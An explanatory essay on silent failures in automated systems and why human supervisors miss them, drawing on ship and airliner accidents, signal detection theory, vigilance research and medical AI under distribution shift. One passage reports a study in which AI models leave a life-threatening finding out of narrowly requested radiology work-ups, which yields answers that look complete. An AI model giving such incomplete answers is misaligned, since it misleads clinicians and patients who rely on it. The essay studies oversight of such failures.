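# How people supervising automated and AI systems respond to failures that give no warning

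## What is a silent failure, and what is the human supervisor's job?

Automated systems fly aircraft, steer ships, run chemical plants and read medical images, and companies now also give AI models long office and programming tasks. In most of these settings, a person, the supervisor, still watches the system and has to step in when it fails. A silent failure occurs when the system stops performing correctly but gives no warning. Nothing prompts the supervisor to act, and the displays may look much the same as when the system is working. Much of the research on this problem comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and its classic cases come from control rooms, cockpits and ships.

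### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard. The officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from that spot, in the deep-water shipping lanes. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

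The ship took its position from GPS satellites. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable pulled away from its connector far enough to interrupt the signal. The signal returned briefly a quarter of an hour later, but was lost for good from about 13:12. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from the last known one using compass heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind and current, and an east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship off course. Averaged over the rest of the voyage, 17 miles of error is about half a knot of sideways drift.

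The receiver marked the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. It then showed two small codes, "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for a missing satellite solution, on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console from which the officers ran the ship. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had connected nothing to it. The receiver's data output carried a flag that marked the positions as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the flag, so the map on the console kept showing the ship on its planned track.

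The NTSB says the crew noticed nothing for "more than 34 hours". That fits a count from departure, but the grounding came 33 hours and 33 minutes after the first loss of signal.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the map. Loran-C, a separate land-based radio system, gave the correct position at the grounding site and showed no sign of a fault during the voyage. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with his mistake at 19:20, when he passed a buoy and took it for the one at the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

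The second officer took over at 20:00. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action.

### How failures differ

The NTSB called this a "silent" failure mode, and the quotation marks are apt because the receiver did signal its failure, for one second, in another room. Whether a failure is silent depends on where the supervisor sits as well as on what the equipment does. A warning that nobody can see or hear from the normal working position has the same effect as no warning.

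Failures can also be sudden or gradual, and the ship experienced both. The signal was lost within minutes, while the position error grew slowly. Silent degradation, the gradual form of silent failure, can be too small to notice at first. Near Bermuda the officers expected GPS and Loran-C to disagree by half a mile to a mile anyway. At half a knot of drift, a diligent officer who compared them an hour after the cable failed would probably have seen nothing odd. By evening the error was more than 15 miles, in waters where the two systems should have agreed to within about 500 metres, so the same check would have clearly exposed the failure. This is a reason to repeat checks even after they have come out clean.

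A failure is also harder to notice when the wrong output looks right. A blank screen may come without an alarm, but anyone who looks at it will know something is wrong, while a plausible error can go unnoticed even when someone is looking at it. The Royal Majesty's crew already knew one kind of GPS trouble, which they called "chopping": the signal degraded, the radar map jumped about the screen, and usually a loud alarm sounded. They recognised it at once and had a routine for it. On the accident voyage, the same receiver produced wrong positions that moved smoothly along the planned track at a believable speed. This violated the design rule that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) set out in *Ironies of Automation*.

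### Detect, diagnose, intervene

When a system fails, its supervisor has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, and intervene by taking over, shutting the system down or calling for help. Intervention can come before diagnosis, as it did on the Royal Majesty. At about 22:20 the ship veered to port and then sharply to starboard, and the second officer switched to manual steering immediately, before knowing why it had swerved. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, checked the position in the chart room and ordered hard right rudder. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. The master learned what had failed only afterward, by having the GPS and Loran-C positions compared. When the crew first noticed a problem, the fault had gone undetected for more than 33 hours, and they had about five minutes left to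 diagnose it and intervene.

A supervisor can also notice a failure in time but fail to diagnose it. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Mica Endsley describes the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew had entered the letter R into the flight computer for a nearby beacon, but the computer's database held a different beacon under that letter, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew noticed a little over a minute later, then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened while the aircraft kept descending towards high ground.

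A supervisor needs what Endsley calls situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. All three levels failed on the Royal Majesty, each in a different way.

At the level of perception, no officer noticed the DR and SOL codes, although all of them knew what the codes meant and read coordinates off the same small screen every hour. The second officer's response to the red lights was a failure of comprehension. He had the lookouts' report, and ships in the lanes generally cannot see the red lights on Nantucket's radio towers, about 30 miles away, but he did not conclude that the ship was outside the lanes. The chief officer's buoy was also a comprehension failure, because he saw a real radar echo but misinterpreted it. Projection failed only because perception and comprehension had failed,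 since an officer who believes he is in a deep-water lane is right to expect deep water ahead.

A person is out of the loop when they no longer control a process and so are slower to detect and correct its failures. Trust is the supervisor's expectation that the system will do its job without being checked. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley list trust, along with workload and risk, among the influences on whether people use automation at all. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself.

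*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates two problems that people often confuse. Missing advice from the machine exposes complacency, and incorrect advice triggers automation bias. Both occurred on the Royal Majesty. The officers received no warning and did not look for problems. They also trusted an incorrect map over the lights and water outside, which the NTSB called "sailing the map display".

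The officers may not have been complacent. The definition depends on how much checking the failure rate and the stakes call for, and the equipment had worked well for about three and a half years, so a low rate of checking doesn't prove complacency by itself. But a check would have taken little effort, which counts against the officers. They were already in the chart room every hour, and the Loran-C receiver was there too. The second officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, a policy that works only if somebody can tell when the GPS has failed. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds complacency where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, which may not describe a calm evening watch very well.

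### Hits, misses and false alarms

It takes two numbers to say how well a supervisor, or an alarm, detects faults. Signal detection theory supplies them. Suppose a supervisor judges 1,000 cases, of which 100 contain a fault (the figures are invented for illustration):

| | Fault present (100) | No fault (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor reports a fault | Hit: 84 | False alarm: 144 |
| Supervisor reports nothing | Miss: 16 | Correct rejection: 756 |

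The hit rate H is 84/100, or 0.84. The false-alarm rate F is 144/900, or 0.16. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the supervisor can tell faulty cases from sound ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For 0.84 it is about 1 and for 0.16 about −1, so d′ is about 2. A supervisor who was guessing would have a d′ of zero. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the supervisor wants before speaking up:

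c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the table, c is about zero, which means the supervisor has no bias toward or against reporting a fault. Suppose the same supervisor becomes more reluctant and reports only 50 of the faults, with 21 false alarms. Sensitivity is still about 2, but c has risen to about 1 and the misses have tripled. A study that gives only the hit rate cannot show whether people have become worse at detecting faults or just less willing to report them.

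Rarity matters more than intuition suggests. If faults turn up with probability p, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

If one case in 1,000 has a fault, d′ is 2, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is about 3.5. A supervisor who applied it perfectly would catch fewer than 1 fault in 100. If a miss is instead about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion falls to zero, and the supervisor would catch 84% of faults. So a supervisor who hardly ever reports anything may be responding sensibly to how rare faults are but ignoring how serious it is to miss one.

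An alarm on the Royal Majesty shows the difference between sensitivity and criterion. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than a set distance. The crew could set this distance, the criterion, anywhere from 10 to 990 metres, and that day it was 200. But once the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log and were practically identical. The alarm had no sensitivity to this fault, so no setting would have helped. The officers were used to hearing this alarm when GPS reception went bad, and the NTSB found that they relied on it instead of reading the receiver's codes.

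The depth alarm could have detected the danger. Its normal setting at sea was 3 metres of water under the keel, but investigators found it set to 0. Someone had chosen that setting to prevent constant false alarms in harbour, and no one had changed it back. The NTSB estimated that at 3 metres, the alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

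Twelve years before the accident, Bainbridge had explained why the supervisor's job tends to be badly designed, in a paper mostly about industrial plants. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not work out how to automate. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

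Taking over from automation is harder than the routine manual work it replaced. If the operator has to step in, something is probably wrong with the process, so it will need unusual actions from someone more skilled than average. Yet automation has removed the practice that builds such skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people recall best what they use often. And the operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

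Bainbridge thought that people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. She then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty fit that description. When a computer does the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem broadly acceptable. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on that person's training.

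The paper offers more argument than evidence. It cites studies for the gap between experienced and inexperienced operators, but none for its claim that manual skill decays with disuse. The Royal Majesty case supports only part of the argument. The master had been at sea for 32 years and the chief officer since 1971, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they had forgotten how to handle a ship, but they had lost the habit of checking one source of position against another. The second officer's preparation fits the argument more closely. He had three weeks of on-the-job training in routine conditions, which the NTSB thought probably gave him very little experience of malfunctions.

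A later commentary, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), applies the argument to the remedies. It argues that training, procedures, design and automation all tend to treat variation in what people do as a liability, although few of these remedies would work unless people adapted them as they went along. The autopilot's makers warned in their manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system, and they proposed another remedy, which was to automate the overseeing in the next stage of development. The position-fix alarm was already a small step toward this.

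## Why does a failing system look normal?

With a little more programming, the Royal Majesty's autopilot would have revealed that the GPS positions were invalid. Other failures are harder to expose, and some stay hidden because the automation is working well. A controller can mask a growing fault by correcting for it, until the controller can correct no further. A fault can also produce the behaviour that the crew expects at that moment. A model trained on examples can return confident answers about cases unlike any in its training data.

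### How a controller hides a growing fault

Masking is automatic compensation that keeps visible performance normal while the underlying fault grows. Picture a heater that holds a room at a set temperature while somebody slowly opens a window. The disturbance, here the loss of heat, grows by 1 unit a minute. The controller integrates the error, which means that it goes on adding effort for as long as any error remains. Its gain is 2 per minute, so each unit of error adds 2 units of effort a minute:

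visible error = disturbance − effort

growth in effort per minute = 2 × visible error, until effort reaches its limit of 10

The error settles at 0.5 units, because at that point the effort grows by 1 unit a minute and keeps pace with the disturbance.

| Minute | Disturbance | Hidden effort | Visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
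| 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The error starts to grow only when the controller's effort reaches its limit, after ten and a half minutes. If the person then switches the controller off, they have to supply its 10 units of effort at once.

In this loop, the visible error depends on how fast the disturbance is growing, not on how big it has become. If the window stopped moving at minute 8, the error would shrink to zero and the room would seem perfect, even though the heater was at four-fifths of its limit. A better controller makes the problem harder to see. With a gain of 20, the error would be 0.05 units, too small for most people to notice, but the heater would reach its limit at almost the same moment. How early an alarm sounds depends on what it measures. An alarm set to sound when the error reaches 1 unit would go off at minute 11, half a minute after the heater reached its limit, while one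 set to sound when the controller's effort reaches 5 units would go off five minutes before the limit.

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe a pattern called decompensation, in which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt while the challenges keep mounting. Automatic responses absorb the disturbance during a long first phase, then suddenly can no longer do so. The paper's examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management, so the capacity that runs out need not be mechanical. Woods and Branlat treat over-reliance on past success as a separate pattern of failure, but the long first phase of decompensation seems likely to produce it, because the system appears to be succeeding throughout.

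### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, with 274 people aboard. After a routine change of thrust, the outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing power altogether. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the right. A pilot would counter that mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot had no control over the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, to hold the right wing up. The flight-recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) look much like the table for the heater:

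| Time | Control wheel, to the left | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | about 7° | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° | 64° right |

Until 10:13:43, almost nothing moved except the wheel. The aircraft leaned slightly to the left, away from the coming danger, and its heading changed by about 4° in nearly three minutes. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly scan its position.

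The captain switched the autopilot off at 10:14:50. Within three or four seconds the control wheel had returned to centre, which removed all of the autopilot's correction when the aircraft was already at 64° of bank. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in about half a minute. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds. Two people suffered serious injuries.

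The crew knew that the engine had failed, but the autopilot hid how much of its available correction it had already used. The NTSB found that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

Masking explains only part of this accident. The instrument that shows bank was directly beside the airspeed indicator the captain was watching. It had begun to tilt to the right by 10:14, most of a minute before he disconnected the autopilot. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

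By then the margin was gone, though a standard procedure would have preserved it. The training manual told pilots to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnect the autopilot. Trimming moves the correction to a control that stays where the pilot leaves it. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights that month, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on.

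### Norman's argument about feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this flight to argue that the problem was automation that compensates without giving any feedback, rather than too much automation, as critics claimed. He made the argument in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), a paper for a Royal Society meeting that appeared in the society's journal in 1990.

He asks the reader to imagine one captain who hands the flying to an autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer. As far as each captain is concerned, the task has been automated. A first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably say, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason. The autopilot would turn the wheel just as far, but nobody would mention it.

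Norman's best evidence is a voluntary report from 1987 about a three-engined airliner with a fuel leak. The autopilot was compensating for a wing that grew lighter as the fuel ran out. The second officer noticed that the level in one tank was dropping although he was feeding all three engines from another. He did not know why, but he mentioned it, and his remark led the crew to the fault. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right, which had been a sign of the fault all along. He told the first officer to take the autopilot off, and the aircraft began to roll because it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

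His account of China Airlines 006 is less reliable. He groups it with cases in which the crew didn't know about the problem, and writes that this crew had too little time to find the cause. According to the NTSB, the flight engineer had told the captain about the engine, and the crew had more than enough time to act. These errors only slightly weaken his argument, because the crew still had no prompt about the control wheel.

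A more serious objection is that the feedback existed in both cases. The wheel was turning in plain sight of everyone in the cockpit. Norman accepts this, so his complaint is that a reading helps only if something draws attention to it. While he was writing, he joined an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer, who had read the report of the original incident, still missed the wheel's position.

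Norman also cites a 1979 commuter aircraft crash on Cape Cod, in which the first officer did not realise the captain had become incapacitated because this captain hardly ever answered callouts. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman takes this as proof that silence is dangerous even without automation. These cases also weaken his thought experiment, which assumes a talkative colleague. Some first officers would speak up about the wheel, but a nervous new one might not. Norman's paper rests on cases and intuition, though he planned a formal test of the two scenarios.

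Designers leave feedback out, he says, because the equipment works without it. He says a program that reports an unusual wheel angle would be easy to write, but the next fault will involve a different system and a different sign. In 1989 nobody knew how to build a general version that gave people the information they needed without alerting them too often.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

A masked fault at least leaves an odd reading that someone could find by looking. In mimicry, the crew can easily see the symptom, but it matches what they expect.

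Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots. The fullest account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, took its height from the left one and switched to the right one only if the left one registered an error. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet but registered no error. So when the crew began the final descent from 2,000 feet, the autothrottle went into a mode meant for the last 27 feet before touchdown and pulled both throttles back to idle.

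Idle throttles might have looked strange on another approach, but a pilot would expect them on this one. Aircraft normally meet the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway, from below. Air traffic control had lined this aircraft up close to the runway without clearing it to a lower altitude, so it had to join the glide path from above, which meant losing height and speed together.

The throttles went to idle at about 10:24:20, with the speed at 168 knots. The crew wanted 160 knots, and later 144 for the landing, so for about a minute idling engines were compatible with the plan. The speed fell below 144 knots at 10:25:23, and from then on the engines should no longer have been at idle. The crew spent the next 24 seconds finishing the landing checklist. Then, at 460 feet, the stick shaker activated, shaking the control column to warn that the wings were about to lose lift.

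The autopilot made the problem worse by masking it. It used the right-hand altimeter, which was accurate, and kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose further as the speed fell. The flight path looked normal while the aircraft got closer to stalling.

There were signs, as there had been on the 747. Both pilots' displays showed RETARD, the name of the throttle mode, and a landing-gear warning had sounded several times during the approach. More than a minute before the stick shaker activated, the third pilot, who was there to observe a training flight, remarked on a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agreed. Like the crew of China Airlines 006, these pilots knew which part had failed but not what depended on it. The Dutch Safety Board says they could not have known, because neither their manuals nor their training explained what a faulty altimeter would do to the throttles.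 But the airspeed indicator showed when the speed began to fall too far, and the Board also faults the crew for not watching their speed and for continuing an approach they should have abandoned at 1,000 feet.

Boeing had reviewed two similar events in 2004, in which the throttles had gone to idle at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that pilots had enough warning to step in. That conclusion is reasonable when idle thrust looks out of place, but much weaker when the approach makes it look normal. Boeing also had little data. Two comparable incidents had occurred shortly before the accident, but the crews did not report them because the fault did not recur on the ground or on the flight home. Turkish Airlines' pilots filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters. A fault that comes and goes without consequences tends to be missing from the statistics a manufacturer uses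 to decide whether it matters.

### Plausible output from a learned model

The Royal Majesty's receiver at least had a code for a missing satellite fix. A learned model, one that gets its behaviour from training examples, often has no equivalent. For example, a model that sorts heart sounds into "normal" and "abnormal" will typically divide 100% between the two labels whatever the input, even if it is a recording of traffic noise.

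The failure usually starts with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. Nothing inside the model breaks, but the patients may be older, the microphones new, or the disease rarer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether physicians notice a worsening model, lists distribution shift as a cause of malfunction, alongside technical errors, faulty inputs and cyberattacks.

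The researchers told their physicians that the heart-sound model had learned from 8,425 recordings of 1,500 people, none older than 21. They also reported that in validation it was right 96% of the time, flagging 97% of the abnormal hearts and clearing 89% of the normal ones. Taken at face value, these figures are consistent only if about seven in eight of the test recordings were abnormal.

Now suppose that a clinic uses the model for screening, where one patient in ten has an abnormal heart, and that its accuracy on each kind of heart is unchanged. The model errs more often on normal hearts, which are now the majority, so its error rate rises from 4% to about 10%. A verdict of "abnormal", which was right about 98% of the time in validation, is right about half the time in the clinic. The model's confidence score will not reflect this change because it is computed from the recording alone.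 A recording that scored 98% in validation will score 98% in the clinic.

Physicians see one plausible answer at a time, but a hospital that tallied the answers would catch this particular shift quickly, even without knowing the correct diagnoses, because the share of patients flagged as abnormal would be about 20% instead of 86%. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that because hospitals and developers can track such shifts in prevalence and in subgroups, they may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

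But tallies can also mislead, because an average can hide differences between groups. Suppose one patient in six is over 65, a group missing from the training data, and the model gets 40% of them wrong while staying at 4% for everyone else. The overall error rate is again 10%. The clinic would see that the model had become somewhat worse, but not that it had become close to useless for patients over 65 and had not changed for the rest.

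An answer can also be correct but leave out what matters most. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four AI models on 64 written radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a separate danger such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the danger almost every time when asked to report everything significant, but much less often when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. In those work-ups, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. A doctor reading a work-up that omits the danger sees a competent answer to the question and no sign that anything is missing.

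The model and the data stay the same and only the instruction changes, so no drift is involved. In another of Shin's conditions, the instruction forbade the models to mention anything except the nodule, and every answer omitted the danger. Those omissions can fairly be explained by the models doing as they were told. That explanation is less convincing for the ordinary request, because a human specialist who spotted a collapsed lung would surely mention it. The scenarios are synthetic, other language models judged the answers, and the preprint has one author and includes some old models. The effect ranged from minimal to complete across seven models, and one flagship model reported the danger regardless. In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a second AI pass with an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding.

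### How many cases does it take to notice?

Even someone who checks the model's answers against the truth needs time to see that its error rate has risen. Suppose the rate rises from 4% to 10%. Errors are 2.5 times as likely at the new rate (10/4), so each error multiplies by 2.5 the odds that the model has worsened. Each correct answer multiplies those odds by 0.94 (90/96), so about 14 correct answers offset the effect of one error. A sequential test multiplies these factors together as answers come in and stops when the product reaches a threshold, such as 100. If the error rate is still 4%, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

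The average number of cases is roughly

cases ≈ ln(threshold) / D

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

where p is the old error rate and q the new one. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it measures how much evidence an average case provides once the model has worsened. The formula divides the evidence required by the evidence per case, with logarithms turning the multiplication into addition.

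| Rise in error rate | Evidence per case (D) | Cases needed, every answer known | Cases needed, one answer in ten known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 10% | 0.034 | about 137 | about 1,370 |
| 4% to 40% | 0.639 | about 7 | about 72 |

An error rate can therefore more than double and still be hard to notice. In 137 cases, the worsened model makes about 14 errors, while the old one would have made 5 or 6. When D is zero, the observations look the same with or without a fault, so further observation can't reveal it. On the Turkish Airlines flight, the idling throttles looked almost the same as they would have without a fault for about a minute.

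Ground truth, the correct answer for each case, is often scarce. If the clinic sees 20 patients a day and learns every correct diagnosis immediately, it needs about a week to detect the rise in errors. If it learns one in ten, it needs more than two months, and in that time the model makes about 80 more errors than it would have at its old rate. If each diagnosis takes a month to confirm by biopsy or follow-up visit, detection takes a month longer.

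Splitting the count by group can greatly reduce the number of patients needed to detect a rise. If the whole rise comes from the one patient in six who is over 65, a test on that group alone needs about 7 such patients, who will be among roughly the first 43 patients seen. A clinic that watches ten groups should require stronger evidence from each, because it has ten chances of a false alarm. If it required odds of 1,000 to 1, it would need about 65 patients in total, still fewer than half of the 137 needed without splitting.

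These figures are optimistic. They hold only if the checker knows both error rates and starts counting when the model changes, and in practice nobody knows when that is. The known answers must also be a fair sample, which they usually are not in screening, because only patients with a positive result get further tests. If the model's threshold for reporting a murmur rises, its record on the patients it flags may even improve, and the murmurs it misses will not be counted however many cases the clinic checks.

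## Why do people miss failures in a system they are watching?

Real supervisors are less steady than the checker in those calculations, who counts every known answer with the same care from first to last. They detect fewer failures as a watch goes on, and they look less often at a machine that has been dependable. They hesitate to report something they almost never see, and sometimes they look at the evidence without noticing it. All of this can happen at once on a quiet watch over a reliable machine, so researchers have tried to separate the causes in the laboratory.

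### Time on watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study lapses among radar operators. His clock test, published in 1948, imitated a radar watch. A pointer moved around a blank dial one small step a second, and at irregular intervals it jumped two steps at once. The observer had to press a key for each double jump. The watch lasted two hours, and each half-hour had about 12 double jumps among some 1,800 steps.

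Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching comes from it. The limit is a little stricter than the clock test supports, because observers still caught most of the jumps at the end of the watch.

Researchers disagree about why people detect less as a watch goes on. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it. People rate these dull tasks as demanding, and their detection tends to decline faster when events come more quickly or when they have to compare each event with a remembered standard. Robertson, Manly and colleagues developed a rival explanation, underload, in the 1990s. They argued that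 the task is so monotonous that people respond without thinking and their attention drifts. One of Mackworth's results fits this view better. When observers got a telephone message partway through the watch urging them to do well, their detection recovered, which is hard to explain if their attention was used up. The exhaustion view can still account for this if people briefly put in more effort when asked.

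Part of the decline in detection may occur because watchers learn how rare the signals are and demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than because their attention lapses. In many later experiments, false alarms fell along with hits, as they would if this were happening. Mackworth worked before signal detection theory, and hit rates alone cannot show whether watchers became less attentive or more cautious.

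The dispute matters in practice because exhausted people need rest, while people with too little to do need more work. But time on watch explains little of what happened on the Royal Majesty, where officers came on watch fresh during the voyage and none of them noticed the codes on the receiver.

### Dependable automation and competing tasks

People can miss many more failures when they have more to do while watching. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. A technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the first experiment in more detail.

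In that experiment, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by switching pumps on and off, while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer on one gauge shifted away from its normal position. If the computer detected this malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

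In the constant-reliability condition, the computer detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the people and 9 for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Both conditions therefore left people an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block to catch themselves.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group did better in every later block. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block. The constant group's rate stayed low, averaging about a third according to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant group then improved but still did not catch up. In a separate test, people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the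 computer was. Having too little to do does not easily explain the misses alone, since the busier people missed more.

Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way, then stop revising it. The experiment did not measure opinions, though, and ordinary learning may be enough to explain the difference. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces the effect, including the advantage of variable reliability, with a computer model built from simple connected units. It also reproduces the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time.

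Detection may have stayed low because people got no sign that they had missed a malfunction. If neither the person nor the computer caught one, it disappeared after ten seconds. Suppose the computer caught 9 of 16 malfunctions and the person noticed a third of the other seven. The person would know of about 11 malfunctions, nine of them fixed by the computer, and would think the computer was about 80% reliable when the true figure was 56%. This may partly explain why people with the less reliable computer did not detect a significantly larger share of its failures than people with the more reliable one. But the experiment divided 24 people among four schedules, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Outside the laboratory, too, a silent failure that nobody notices looks the same as a success.

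Real automation rarely fails several times in ten minutes. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman used only one failure in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the people who were also doing the other flight tasks noticed it, and fewer noticed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. So the effect of time on watch appears even when there is only one signal to detect. But each person had only one hit or miss, so the result cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a shift in criterion.

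Users of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, are in much the same position as the busy group. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that these users pursue their own goals while approving the agent's steps, one request after another. The paper describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that relies on earlier studies and users' own reports, so it makes the comparison plausible but does not measure how many errors these users miss.

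### Rare faults

Mackworth's double jumps lasted only a moment, so an observer who looked away missed them. In medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. People still miss rare targets under those conditions. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the displays contained a tool, observers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a display had no tool.

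Even an ideal observer would miss more when faults are rare. Suppose each case gives the supervisor an impression of strength x, which varies along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is −d′/2 for sound cases and +d′/2 for faulty ones. An impression of strength x is then e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one. If a proportion p of cases is faulty, reporting a fault has the lower expected cost when

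p × (cost of a miss) × e^(d′x) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Solving for x gives the earlier formula for the best criterion, c. With d′ at 2, it becomes

c = ½ × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

The supervisor reports every case in which x is above c, and so catches a proportion Φ(d′/2 − c) of the faults, where Φ is the share of the normal curve below a given point. The best possible results are:

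| Cases with a fault | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Faults caught | Sound cases wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
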